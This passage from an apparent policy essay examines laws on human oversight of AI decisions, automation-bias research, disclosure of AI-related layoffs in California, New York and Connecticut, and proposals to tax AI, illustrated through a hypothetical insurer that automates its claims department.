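Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric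 identification, such as matching faces at a distance, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The high-risk list includes systems for hiring and dismissing workers, assessing eligibility for public benefits, and helping judges research and apply the law. It also includes systems that price life and health insurance, but not those that handle ordinary claims for burst pipes. If the invented insurer operated in the EU, the oversight duties would cover software that chose which handlers to dismiss, but probably not the software that replaced those handlers. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

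### California's law on automated firing

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed McNerney's second attempt, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. From July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision and tell the worker in writing that it has done so. If the human can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The law covers state and local government as well as private employers.

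The human reviewer may corroborate the decision with personnel files, work product or witness interviews, but may also use the data that went into the system, which seems to be a serious weakness. Suppose the software ranks a claims handler as slow because it failed to count 60 of the claims she closed. A reviewer who checks her score against the same count will find that it matches. The handler can ask for a description of her data and might spot the missing claims, but by then she has lost her job.

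National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts litigation over the term. A manager could say the score was only one of several things she considered. The legislature partly anticipated this. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. That should help workers a lot, since the employer has nearly all the evidence.

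The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, that a human should make the final decision on any firing or discipline and document the reason. Employers would then owe workers a human decision regardless of how much the software had contributed.

SB 947 is much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. The earlier bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, protected independent contractors, and usually required notice before an employer used the system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Because SB 947 does not cover hiring, it does not help job applicants like Derek Mobley.

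Nor do most of the 300 handlers. If the insurer's managers decide to close the claims department, people have made that decision, and SB 947 doesn't apply. It would apply if the insurer dismissed 263 handlers and relied on a scoring system to pick them. This may be fairly common, since Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* cites a figure of one in four managers who use AI to help choose whom to cut "often or all the time". If the insurer skipped the review for all 263, and each dismissal counted as one violation, the civil penalty of $500 per violation would come to $131,500. The state could also seek punitive damages, which might deter the insurer more, but the automation saves it $20 million a year. (A companion law, SB 951, adds details about automation to layoff notices.)

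### Licensed work, courts and company boards

Rules for the professions usually reserve the work itself. This looks like much stronger protection, but it depends on what counts as delegating the work. California's SB 574, signed on the same day, prohibits lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. Engadget reports that this stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" such as drafting briefs. But the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) lets lawyers use AI to assist them and doesn't define where assistance ends and delegation begins. A lawyer who had AI write the first draft, took reasonable steps to check and correct it, and told the court she had used AI could plausibly argue that she had delegated nothing.

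A more precise duty in SB 574 requires a lawyer responsible for a court filing to personally verify every citation in it. Judges can enforce this easily because anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist. The duty also addresses an existing problem, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on faulty AI output. No legislator voted against the bill in the final votes. But the bill leaves law firms free to hire fewer people. If a brief used to take a junior lawyer 30 hours and now takes 4 hours of checking, the firm can comply fully with about an eighth of the labour.

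SB 574 is stricter about arbitrators, the private decision-makers parties choose instead of a court. They may not delegate "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI. For judges, the statute only directs the Judicial Council, which sets rules for California's courts, to revisit its standard on generative AI. The courts had adopted their rules in late 2025, according to the Daily Journal.

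There are probably better reasons than accuracy to keep human judges. Even if software predicted appeal results better than a judge did, a defendant might reasonably want the person sending him to prison to have listened to him. Judges also restrain the rest of the government, which is harder to do if the government can buy, configure or switch off whatever decides its cases. Both reasons favour a rule that stays in place even as AI improves. The preamble to the EU's AI Act takes this view, saying the final decision in court must remain a human activity.

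Health care has some of the firmest rules. California's AB 1979 forbids hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence (GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). According to the California Hospital Association, an earlier draft would have banned AI tools from any activity involving professional judgment. The association said it supported human authority but objected to such a broad ban. The final version lets clinicians use AI advice if they can still exercise independent judgment.

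States disagree about whether AI should provide psychotherapy. Illinois, Maine, Rhode Island and Vermont require it to come from a qualified professional, and Nevada bans companies from offering AI mental health chatbots, according to a National Law Review article. Colorado lets companies offer them but will stop health plans from paying for AI psychotherapy. Utah permits them if they disclose that they are AI. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a ban, SB 903, as too broad. A ban preserves therapists' work very effectively, but it may leave patients who can't find or afford a therapist without help. Whether those patients are better off without chatbots depends on how good the chatbots are, so lawmakers who justify a ban by accuracy need evidence about them. They need less evidence if they justify it by the value of human relationships, although patients might still wonder why they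 can't make that choice themselves.

States such as Delaware require company directors to be human. The requirement gives courts someone to hold responsible, but it does little to preserve human judgment if the directors always vote as an AI system advises. The law may also require only one director, even for a company with thousands of AI agents.

### How often reviewers defer to AI

Most of these rules assume that a person will notice and reject bad advice from a machine. A California Legislature analysis of AB 1979 cites a fall in performance from 73% to 62% and concludes that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". The figures match an experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023).

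Researchers asked 457 clinicians in the United States to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. Advice from these models lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Some clinicians also saw images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, which might have revealed that it was relying on the wrong features, but these clinicians did little better.

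Training human reviewers may not be enough to keep them from following an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. They randomly assigned the doctors to receive either normal advice from a language model or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The first group scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The study was small, and doctors may take more care with real patients than with written cases.

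The results are similar for hiring, where there is often no correct answer to check against. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI system. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or the advice favoured no racial group. When the system favoured one group, people also favoured that group's candidates, in up to 90% of cases under the strongest bias. The participants were not professional recruiters, who might have resisted more. Still, an employer could have someone like these participants make the final choice and end up with nearly the same hires as if a biased system had decided alone.

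People don't always defer to algorithms. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because their experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on algorithms, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. It is also possible that people trust both algorithms and experts too much.

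Deferring to an AI agent is often sensible. If the agent is right about 98 claims in 100, a reviewer who always agrees with it will be right just as often, and may do worse by trying harder. But her approval then gives the policyholder no information beyond the agent's decision.

### Does human review make flawed systems acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, such as catching errors and correcting for bias. Yet the policies make it seem acceptable to use an algorithm that officials would otherwise have considered too unreliable. When something goes wrong, the agency that bought the system and the company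 that sold it can blame the employee who approved its output.

A regulator might never approve software that refuses insurance claims on its own and is wrong in one refusal out of ten. The insurer could get approval by adding a reviewer and promising that a human makes every final decision. If the reviewer catches almost none of the errors, policyholders are about as badly off as they would have been under the version the regulator rejected, and the insurer can blame the reviewer.

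Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Green is writing about government, where people can't choose another provider, but a state insurance department could ask insurers for the same evidence.

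California came close to dealing with the blame problem in 2026. Liz Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly that health care workers get the blame if they follow the machine when it is wrong, and risk retaliation if they override it. Her bill (GovBuddy, *AB 2575*, 2026) would have barred employers from punishing staff solely for overriding AI advice or relying on it. It would also have stopped AI developers and hospitals from arguing that a worker's failure to override the system freed them from liability. Newsom vetoed it, though Holland & Knight report that he commended its goals. Californian clinics therefore have to let licensed staff use their own judgment, but those staff don't have the specific protection from their employers that Ortega proposed.

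The best reply to Green is that his evidence is about badly designed oversight. A law can require that reviewers have enough time and information, and the authority to reverse a decision. Such requirements are unusual partly because they cost money, but the cost may be smaller than it seems.

### Seventy-two seconds

Suppose one reviewer has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day. Without any breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. In that time she must open the file, read what happened, compare it with the insurance policy, check the AI agent's reasoning and record her view. She could perhaps do this for a cracked windscreen, but not for a house fire with 40 pages of estimates.

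The insurer settles 200,000 claims a year, or 800 on each of 250 working days. Two people could nominally review them all by handling 400 a day each. The 300 handlers who used to do the work spent an average of three hours on each claim. The table shows how many reviewers the insurer would need, and what they would cost, if a law set a minimum time for each review. It assumes that a reviewer costs $80,000 a year, as a handler did.

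| Time per claim | Claims per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed | Review cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 400 | 2 | $0.80 |
| 15 minutes | 32 | 25 | $10 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 100 | $40 |
| 3 hours | 2.7 | 300 | $120 |

In the earlier example, automation cut the cost of a claim from $120 to $20. A full hour of human review would raise that to $60, so the insurer would still save half. It could save more by reviewing only refusals, since few policyholders want a human to reconsider a claim paid in full. If the agents refuse 10% of claims, that is 80 a day, and ten reviewers could spend an hour on each, adding an average of $4 per claim across all claims. For accuracy and dignity, this looks much better than a brief review of every claim. But it employs 10 people instead of 100, so someone who wants the rule mainly to preserve human roles might prefer an hour's review of every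 claim, even though it is more wasteful.

Giving reviewers more time doesn't by itself make them pay attention. A regulator could test whether they do by having the insurer slip files with known mistakes into the queue, much as airport security services add fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. If a reviewer misses 18 of 20 planted errors, her review offers little protection, and the regulator has the kind of evidence Green asks for. The insurer could also have reviewers decide some claims before they see the agent's recommendation, which would show how often they disagree with it when it hasn't influenced them.

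A reviewer's authority is harder to guarantee under at-will employment. If she reverses 30 refusals a month and her colleagues reverse two, the insurer can dismiss her for being slow or difficult, unless a statute like AB 2575 forbids it. Her colleagues would notice the dismissal and might become less willing to reverse refusals. A reviewer also can't see what the agent's summary of a file left out if she reads only the summary, so she needs the original documents and enough experience to know what is missing.

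That experience may become scarce. The first reviewers would be former handlers who had settled thousands of claims themselves. If the insurer stops hiring handlers, its reviewers in 15 years may have only ever checked an AI agent's work, and may have little basis for disagreeing with it. A law could require reviewers to settle some claims from start to finish, as pilots practise flying by hand. This would add to the cost, and legislators would have to see the need for it well before the first reviewers retired.

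Even very good reviewers control less than the handlers did. They can reverse a refusal that misapplies the insurer's instructions, but they don't set those instructions. Suppose an executive tells the agents to treat any leak that lasted more than a day as gradual damage, which the insurer doesn't cover. The reviewers would find that most of the refusals follow the instruction correctly. When 300 people had to carry out such an instruction, some would have argued with it, and others would have applied it only when it seemed fair. To preserve that influence, a law would have to give people a say in the instructions as well as in individual claims, and none of the rules in California or the EU clearly does so.

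## Notice, reporting and bargaining when work is automated

Rules that reserve decisions for humans limit what an employer can automate. Other laws let the employer decide but require it to disclose the change, delay it or negotiate over it. Disclosure can give evidence of displacement to legislators who want to see it before doing more. Delay gives workers time to look for other jobs. Negotiation lets workers ask for something in return, such as retraining or severance pay.

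US legislators have so far concentrated on disclosure, and California shows how hard it is to get even that through a legislature.

### How California's bill shrank

As of April 2026, SB 951, a bill by state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, would have required 90 days' notice before automation eliminated 25 jobs or 25% of the workforce, whichever was fewer. According to the National Law Review, the notice would have had to identify the AI system and its vendor, justify its use and say whether retraining was available. Employers with more than 100 workers would have needed good cause to dismiss affected workers during those 90 days, and would have had to give them the first bid on other open positions.

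The hypothetical insurer's 300 claims handlers would have had a month more notice than under the federal WARN Act. The right to bid first on open jobs would have helped fewer of them. If a quarter of the site's other 500 staff leave each year, about 31 positions open up in 90 days, or roughly one for every ten handlers.

The April bill also required employers to report permanent hiring freezes.

Amendments removed most of this, as CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) records. The notice period fell to 60 days, the same as California already required for layoffs of 50 or more people. By late June the bill covered only layoffs of at least 50 workers "caused in whole" by automation, according to Thomson Reuters (2026), so an employer with any other reason for the layoffs could have argued that it didn't apply. Legislators then rewrote the bill to amend the state's existing layoff-notice law rather than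 create a separate act, and the right to bid first was lost in that change. They kept the report on hiring freezes at that stage but cut it before the final votes on 31 August.

The version of California's SB 951 that Governor Newsom signed applies when automation causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) requires the employer to state in the layoff notice the number, occupations and locations of the jobs lost to automation, the functions it will automate, and the type of technology. The notice must begin with the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement". The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide summary every quarter. The law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* that the thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties are unchanged.

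Legislators removed the requirement that employers report hiring freezes. Instead, the department must send the legislature one report of its own by January 2028. The statute lists four subjects for that report, including whether employers should have to announce that they have stopped hiring, but the department has to cover only "one or more" of them, so it could leave that question out.

California's existing law is stricter than the federal one in one way, because it treats the dismissal of 50 people as a mass layoff even if they are a small share of the site's workforce. The insurer could not avoid giving notice by keeping 37 handlers and dismissing 263. But it could dismiss up to 49 people every 31 days and finish in seven rounds without reaching the state's threshold, although the federal plant-closing rule might still apply.

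### Five disclosure measures

Connecticut, New York and Congress have chosen different ways to get information from employers about automation. Some add a question to a notice that employers already have to send, while others require regular reports whether or not anyone loses a job.

| Measure | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | What the employer discloses | Status and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
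| California SB 951 | Sites with 75 or more workers | A layoff of 50 or more in 30 days, a closure or a distant relocation, if automation is a substantial cause | Jobs lost, functions automated, type of technology | Starts 1 January 2027; back pay and up to $500 a day for failing to give notice |
| New York's layoff-notice question | Employers that file state layoff notices | Any layoff that requires notice | Whether the layoff is related to AI | In use since 2025; unclear whether an answer is mandatory |
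| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Businesses with more than 50 people, and all listed companies | Every year | Jobs cut, added and left unfilled because of AI, and how the business uses AI | Awaiting the governor's decision; up to $500 a day for failing to report |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers that file layoff notices | Any layoff that requires notice | Whether the layoff is connected to AI or other new technology | In effect since October 2026 |
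| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Major companies and federal agencies | Every quarter | Layoffs, hires, retraining and unfilled positions due substantially to AI | Pending in Congress |

The start date for SB 951 comes from National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures*. Giella gives July 2027, but the statute sets no such date. SB 951 has no separate penalty for leaving out the details about AI, so a court would have to decide whether a notice without them counts as notice.

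Giella describes Connecticut's law as covering both layoff notices and the use of AI in hiring. From October 2027, employers must also tell applicants and employees in writing if AI substantially influenced a decision to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss them, according to National Law Review's *Employment Law This Week* (2026). This notice might help a handler whom software selected for dismissal, but it would tell her much less if managers closed her whole department.

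Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Clarity Act in November 2025. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, the Department of Labor would publish the results on the Bureau of Labor Statistics website and analyse net employment trends twice a year. House members introduced their own version in the summer of 2026.

New York's AI Labor Information Act is the most ambitious of the state measures. It passed the Senate 38 to 22 and the Assembly 105 to 35, according to The Post-Journal (2026). Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, first wanted to tax companies that replaced workers with AI, but dropped the tax. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide on the bill, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Smith Moses' bill-tracking page, *Businesses Must Report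 AI Hiring*, lists the Assembly version as passed by the Senate and shows no signature.

It is hard to predict what Governor Hochul will do. She signed the RAISE Act after negotiating amendments, but in November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) quotes her as objecting to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". She could make the same objection to a bill under which a large insurer and a bakery with 60 employees would answer identical questions.

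If Hochul signs, New York will have the only state law in the table under which employers report a hiring freeze. The bill, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), calls for an estimate of previously filled positions that a business has decided not to fill because of AI. Suppose the insurer were in New York and began its 18-month freeze in January 2027. It would report about 200 unfilled positions by 1 March 2028. The state would have 120 days to publish its annual report, so the public might first see these losses at the end of June 2028, when the freeze ended. The report would show totals by sector, region and size of business, and need not name the insurer. It could help legislators prepare for the next wave of automation, but it would come too late to help anyone who might have wanted one of those 200 jobs.

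### Why has no New York notice cited AI?

In the year after New York began asking whether layoffs were related to AI, no layoff notice in the state cited it, according to Giella. Yet employers nationwide attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all the cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas.

Perhaps AI has caused few large layoffs in New York. Hudson Valley Post's *Every New York Company Cutting Jobs So Far In 2026* (2026) lists 30 entries from about six weeks of the state's notices, covering nearly 3,000 jobs. Bus companies, an airline, a sugar refinery and several charities account for many of them, and these employers were probably not automating mental work. In a June 2026 Gallup poll cited by the National Law Review, only 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason. But workers may not know the real reason,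 and Gallup noted that AI can make a restructuring possible without the employer describing the cuts as AI-driven.

Even so, it is surprising that no notices gave AI as a reason. At the pace of the Hudson Valley Post's list, New York employers would file about 260 notices a year. If AI was a reason for 2% of them and every employer said so, the chance of no notice mentioning it all year would be about 1 in 200, or about 1 in 14 if the share was 1%. So either the true share is tiny, far below the 21% of job cuts attributed to AI nationally, or some employers are not giving AI as a reason when they should.

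Employers have little reason to give this information. An insurer that ticks the box may attract bad publicity and anger legislators, and it risks very little by leaving the box blank. Michael Goldfarb, the employment lawyer Giella interviewed, said "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until employers have clear guidance on what counts and whether they have to answer.

Employers have the opposite incentive when they talk to investors. Oracle reported in its 2026 annual filing that adopting AI had reduced its workforce, in a year when it shed about 21,000 people. Employers' incentives might therefore make the national count too high, just as they make New York's too low. The national count also includes announced cuts across the country, many of which would not require a notice in New York.

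Researchers could test this fairly easily by finding companies that publicly blamed AI for a particular round of layoffs and checking how they answered the question in their New York notices for the same layoffs. If several had told investors that AI was the reason but left the box blank, that would be strong evidence of avoidance. If hardly any had filed a notice in New York, the first explanation would look more plausible. Until someone does this, New York's count of zero seems to be better evidence that the question is weak than that AI displaced no workers.

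### One layoff with several causes

Honest employers would struggle with these questions too. Suppose the insurer loses a quarter of its business in the same year that its AI agents become good enough to settle claims. The lost business alone would have eliminated 75 of its 300 handlers' jobs, but the agents could have replaced all 300 handlers even if business had stayed the same. If the insurer dismisses everyone, it is unclear whether AI caused 225 of the job losses or all 300.

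The answer also depends on each law's wording. Under the June version of SB 951, the insurer could have argued that automation caused none of the layoffs "in whole", because lost business also contributed. The signed version requires only a "substantial part", which should cover at least 225 of the layoffs. New York's bill counts people displaced "in full or in part" because of AI, which probably covers all 300. Someone comparing the two states' figures might conclude that AI was displacing more people in New York, even though the employers had behaved identically.

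Layoffs are harder to classify when AI helps people work faster without replacing any of them. If an AI assistant makes each handler 20% more productive, 250 handlers can do the work of 300. The insurer might then dismiss 50 people, although no software does any one person's job. SB 951 applies to technology "replacing or automating employment positions", so the insurer could argue that it doesn't cover these layoffs. New York's bill refers to the "use" of AI, so it would count them. If the insurer took on 20% more customers instead, the assistant would displace nobody.

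David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar objection to the New York bill in the National Law Review's article. He said most AI tools raise productivity instead of directly replacing people, and that data that ignored this difference would be inconsistent. He would rather legislators focused on retraining. Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, worried that inaccurate totals could lead legislators to the wrong conclusions.

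These objections are better reasons to improve the questions than to drop them. A state could ask employers how many of the dismissed workers they would have kept if they had not adopted AI. In the example of the lost business, the answer is 225. Employers would still be giving estimates, but they would all be estimating the same thing. New York's bill lets the labor department write standard forms and add reporting requirements, so the department could probably add this question without another statute.

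A state could also ask for facts that don't require judging causes. The insurer knows how many claims it received, how many handlers it employed, and how many claims it settled without a person. If claims stayed at 200,000 a year while handlers fell from 300 to 40 and automated settlements rose from none to 170,000, a statistician could learn a lot without asking why anyone left. An insurer would also find these numbers harder to distort, because it needs most of them to run the business.

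California's AI-unemployment tracker uses claims for unemployment benefits, according to Mondaq's *AI In The Empire State, Two Bills Could Create New Compliance Obligations* (2026), so it doesn't depend on employers' explanations. Claims data are frequent and cover layoffs too small to require notice, but they can't show directly why someone lost a job, and they largely miss graduates who never got one. Frazier suggests that New York work with AI companies, which can see how customers use their models. A company's records might show that an insurer's AI agents had processed a million documents, but not what happened to the people who used to read them.

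Congress has not settled on an approach to AI's effects on jobs. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes six bills introduced in the year to March 2026, including the Clarity Act. The bills mostly aim to collect better data or pay for training. GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or predict which workers will lose their jobs. It also doubts that training programmes, grants and tax credits could grow quickly enough if AI displaced people faster than earlier technologies did. It would add stronger unemployment insurance and policies that expand as the effects on jobs grow.

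A later draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has separate sections on WARN Act disclosures and on adding questions about AI to federal surveys. Surveys seem more promising than disclosures for measuring displacement because they can reach firms that never announce a layoff. An employer also has less reason to give a misleading answer if the government publishes only totals.

### What bargaining adds

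None of the five measures requires an employer to negotiate. Once the notice period ends, the insurer can dismiss all 300 handlers, whatever they said during it, and they have no union contract.

Allianz Partners, by contrast, negotiated with works councils for six months before its European cuts. It isn't clear how much the staff gained, but a rough calculation shows why an employer might offer better terms if talks can delay its plans. Automation would save the invented insurer $20 million a year, so a six-month delay would cost it $10 million, or about $33,000 per handler. A handler on $60,000 a year would earn $30,000 over those six months. Both sides should therefore prefer an immediate payment of, say, $32,000 to six months of talks. If talks couldn't delay its plans, the insurer would have no financial reason to offer anything.

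This also answers part of the objection that such laws waste the gains from automation. The delay would be wasteful, but the insurer can avoid it by sharing some of the savings. The two sides could still disagree about how long the talks would last and waste several months finding out.

Bargaining can also deal with questions that statutes handle badly. An agreement could set a minimum number of handlers, reserve some vacancies for them, or let them help decide which claims the agents may refuse. A minimum staffing level would restrict even a hiring freeze, which federal notice law doesn't cover. The negotiators know the work, so they don't need a definition of AI that suits every employer in the state. But the union represents people who already work there. If money is short, existing handlers may accept a hiring freeze in exchange for job security, which would keep future applicants from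 being hired.

A legal right to bid first on vacancies can conflict with an existing union contract, as the National Law Review noted about the April version of SB 951. If the contract awards vacancies by seniority, a worker with two years' service might have a statutory claim to a job that the contract gives to a colleague with twenty. A legislature that wants to support bargaining has to specify which rule takes priority.

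The timing of notice may matter more than its length. Until the insurer has working AI agents, it needs its handlers to settle 800 claims a day, and probably also to explain how they do it so that engineers can build and test the agents. If the handlers went on strike then, unsettled claims would pile up immediately. Once the agents can settle claims on their own, a strike would do the insurer very little harm. Notice given 60 days before dismissal will usually arrive after that point, and extending it to 90 days would not help much if the insurer had spent two years developing the system. Workers would have much more bargaining power if the employer had to inform them when it decided to build or buy the agents.

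Many AI projects fail, and an employer that had to announce each one might alarm its staff needlessly or lose good people it still needed. A law could limit this duty to projects that the employer expects to replace a substantial number of jobs, although this would bring back the problem of estimating what AI will do.

New York has gone further for some public employees. A law signed in February 2026 bars their employers from using AI in ways that harm existing rights under collective agreements or lead to dismissal, displacement or loss of benefits, according to BillTrack50. These workers don't have to make concessions in bargaining to get this protection, at least until the provisions expire in July 2028. Applying the same rule to private insurers would be far more controversial, because a public agency can ask taxpayers to pay for staff it doesn't need, while an insurer that keeps such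 staff may lose customers to a competitor in another state.

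## Taxing automation and sharing its gains

Bargaining shares the savings from automation only with people who have someone to bargain for them, which leaves out the hypothetical insurer's claims handlers and the graduates it never hires. A tax could collect part of the savings however the jobs disappeared, and the government could spend the money on people who lost out without being laid off. Some advocates add that a tax on AI would only cancel an advantage that tax law already gives machines.

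### Does tax law favour automation?

A firm that wants to keep its costs down will automate a task if

c(1 + t_k) < w(1 + t_w)

where c is the cost of the AI, w is the wage for the same output, and t_k and t_w are the tax rates on capital and labour. Suppose capital bears a tax of 5% and labour 25%. The firm then gains by automating even when the AI costs up to 19% more than the worker, because 1.25 divided by 1.05 is about 1.19. If the AI costs $115 and the worker $100, the firm compares $120.75 with $125 and saves $4.25 by automating, although the AI uses up $15 more in resources.

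Those rates are only an illustration, and people disagree about how large the gap is in the United States, or whether there is one. RAND's *Preserving Jobs and Tax Revenue in the Age of AI* (2026) attributes the gap to two provisions. Employers pay payroll tax on every worker but not on software, and they may write off expensive equipment before it wears out. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* argues that the tax code does not favour automation. Firms deduct a worker's full pay in the year they pay it, but traditionally had to spread the deduction for a machine over several years, which made it worth less. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 ended that difference for short-lived assets, but it remains for most long-lived ones.

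RAND compares the write-off for a machine with how fast the machine wears out, while Muresianu compares it with the tax treatment of wages. His comparison seems more relevant to a firm choosing between a worker and a machine, but it leaves out the payroll tax, which applies to wages and not to machines. A firm that rents AI by the month can deduct the fee at once, so the write-off rules matter mostly to whoever owns the data centre.

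The remaining tax bias is too small to explain why the insurer uses AI agents. An employer's payroll tax is 7.65% of most wages, or about $1.4 million a year for 300 handlers on $60,000 each. Abolishing it would cut the cost of settling a claim by hand from $120 to about $113, while the AI agents settle one for $20. Congress would have to tax the agents at 500% to make them as expensive as the handlers. Tax bias matters when AI and a person are close in value for money, which may be true of a lot of early automation but isn't true of this claims department.

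### When economists would tax robots

A "robot tax" is a tax on machines or software that replace workers. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* notes that some supporters of taxing computing power want to slow job losses, while others want to replace the tax revenue that workers used to provide. It is hard to do both with one tax. In the example of the $115 AI, raising the tax on AI from 5% to 9% would make the firm keep the worker, so the government would collect nothing from the AI. The same 9% tax on the insurer's AI agents, which cost $20 a claim, would raise $1.80 a claim but save no jobs.

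Economists usually advise governments to tax what people earn or consume, not the inputs firms use in production. The Cato Institute (2026) calls taxes on inputs some of the most damaging ways to raise revenue, and argues that workers end up paying them because they reduce investment and wages. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, compares a compute tax to taxing ladders to protect people who climb coconut trees with their bare hands. He would make ladders cheap, and would "tax the coconuts" if a society wants to redistribute.

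This advice is sound if the government taxes the gains from automation and shares them with the workers it displaces. But no US law makes the insurer compensate the claims handlers it replaces with AI, and without compensation, a tax that slows automation may be better for them than nothing. The tax should probably shrink over time, because students can avoid careers that AI is taking over, while a 55-year-old handler cannot easily start again. A robot tax also makes sense where the tax code favours machines over workers, though cutting payroll tax would remove the same bias without making AI more expensive.

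The calculation changes if labour's share of income falls sharply. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment and Mitigate Federal Revenue Impacts* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of federal revenue comes from labour, and cites estimates that AI could displace 10% to 15% of working hours over 10 to 15 years. If taxes on labour fell in proportion and nothing replaced them, the government would lose roughly 7% to 10% of its revenue. Other revenue would probably replace them, since AI should also raise profits and growth. Iselin and Nunn's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) projects that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to $216 billion by 2030, although the gain would be smaller if more of the new income went to capital. Muresianu expects labour to keep its share, which has stayed near 70% of net income since 1940.

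If he is wrong, higher taxes on wages won't make up the difference. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper on token taxes, reproduces a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of the economy. The limit is s / (1 + εs), where s is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, the limit is 37.5% of the economy when labour's share is 60%, 16.7% when it is 20%, and about 9% when it is 10%.

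Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, want to move the main burden of taxation away from labour. They would tax the final services people buy, and spare productive investment, while people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxing accumulation by AI systems directly might become desirable, but only in a later economy where those systems accumulate resources for themselves.

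A token tax is a tax on the text or other data that an AI system processes, measured in units called tokens. Irwin and his co-authors would add a percentage to the price of tokens and, following Korinek and Lockwood, would exempt business use. A student who pays for a chatbot would pay the tax, but an insurer that uses the same model to run its claims department would not. This exemption is good tax design if the aim is to raise money without distorting production, but it gives the insurer's claims handlers no protection.

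### The bills in Congress

By contrast, Representative Greg Casar proposed a higher tax rate for AI that big corporations use in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026). He called slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug" because it would give workers time to adapt. The bill he introduced in August with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs is one of several 2026 proposals to tax AI companies or prepare for unemployment.

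| Sponsor | Main measure | Rate or trigger | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | Tax on companies that develop or sell large AI models | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher, rising when unemployment passes 5% | Create public-interest jobs |
| Kelly | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and excess profits | 5% of advertising revenue; 50% of excess profits | Fund retraining, among other options |
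| Wyden | Longer unemployment benefits | 52 weeks if unemployment reaches 8.5% | Support and retrain displaced workers |
| Sanders | One-time tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares | 50% of equity | Create a public wealth fund |

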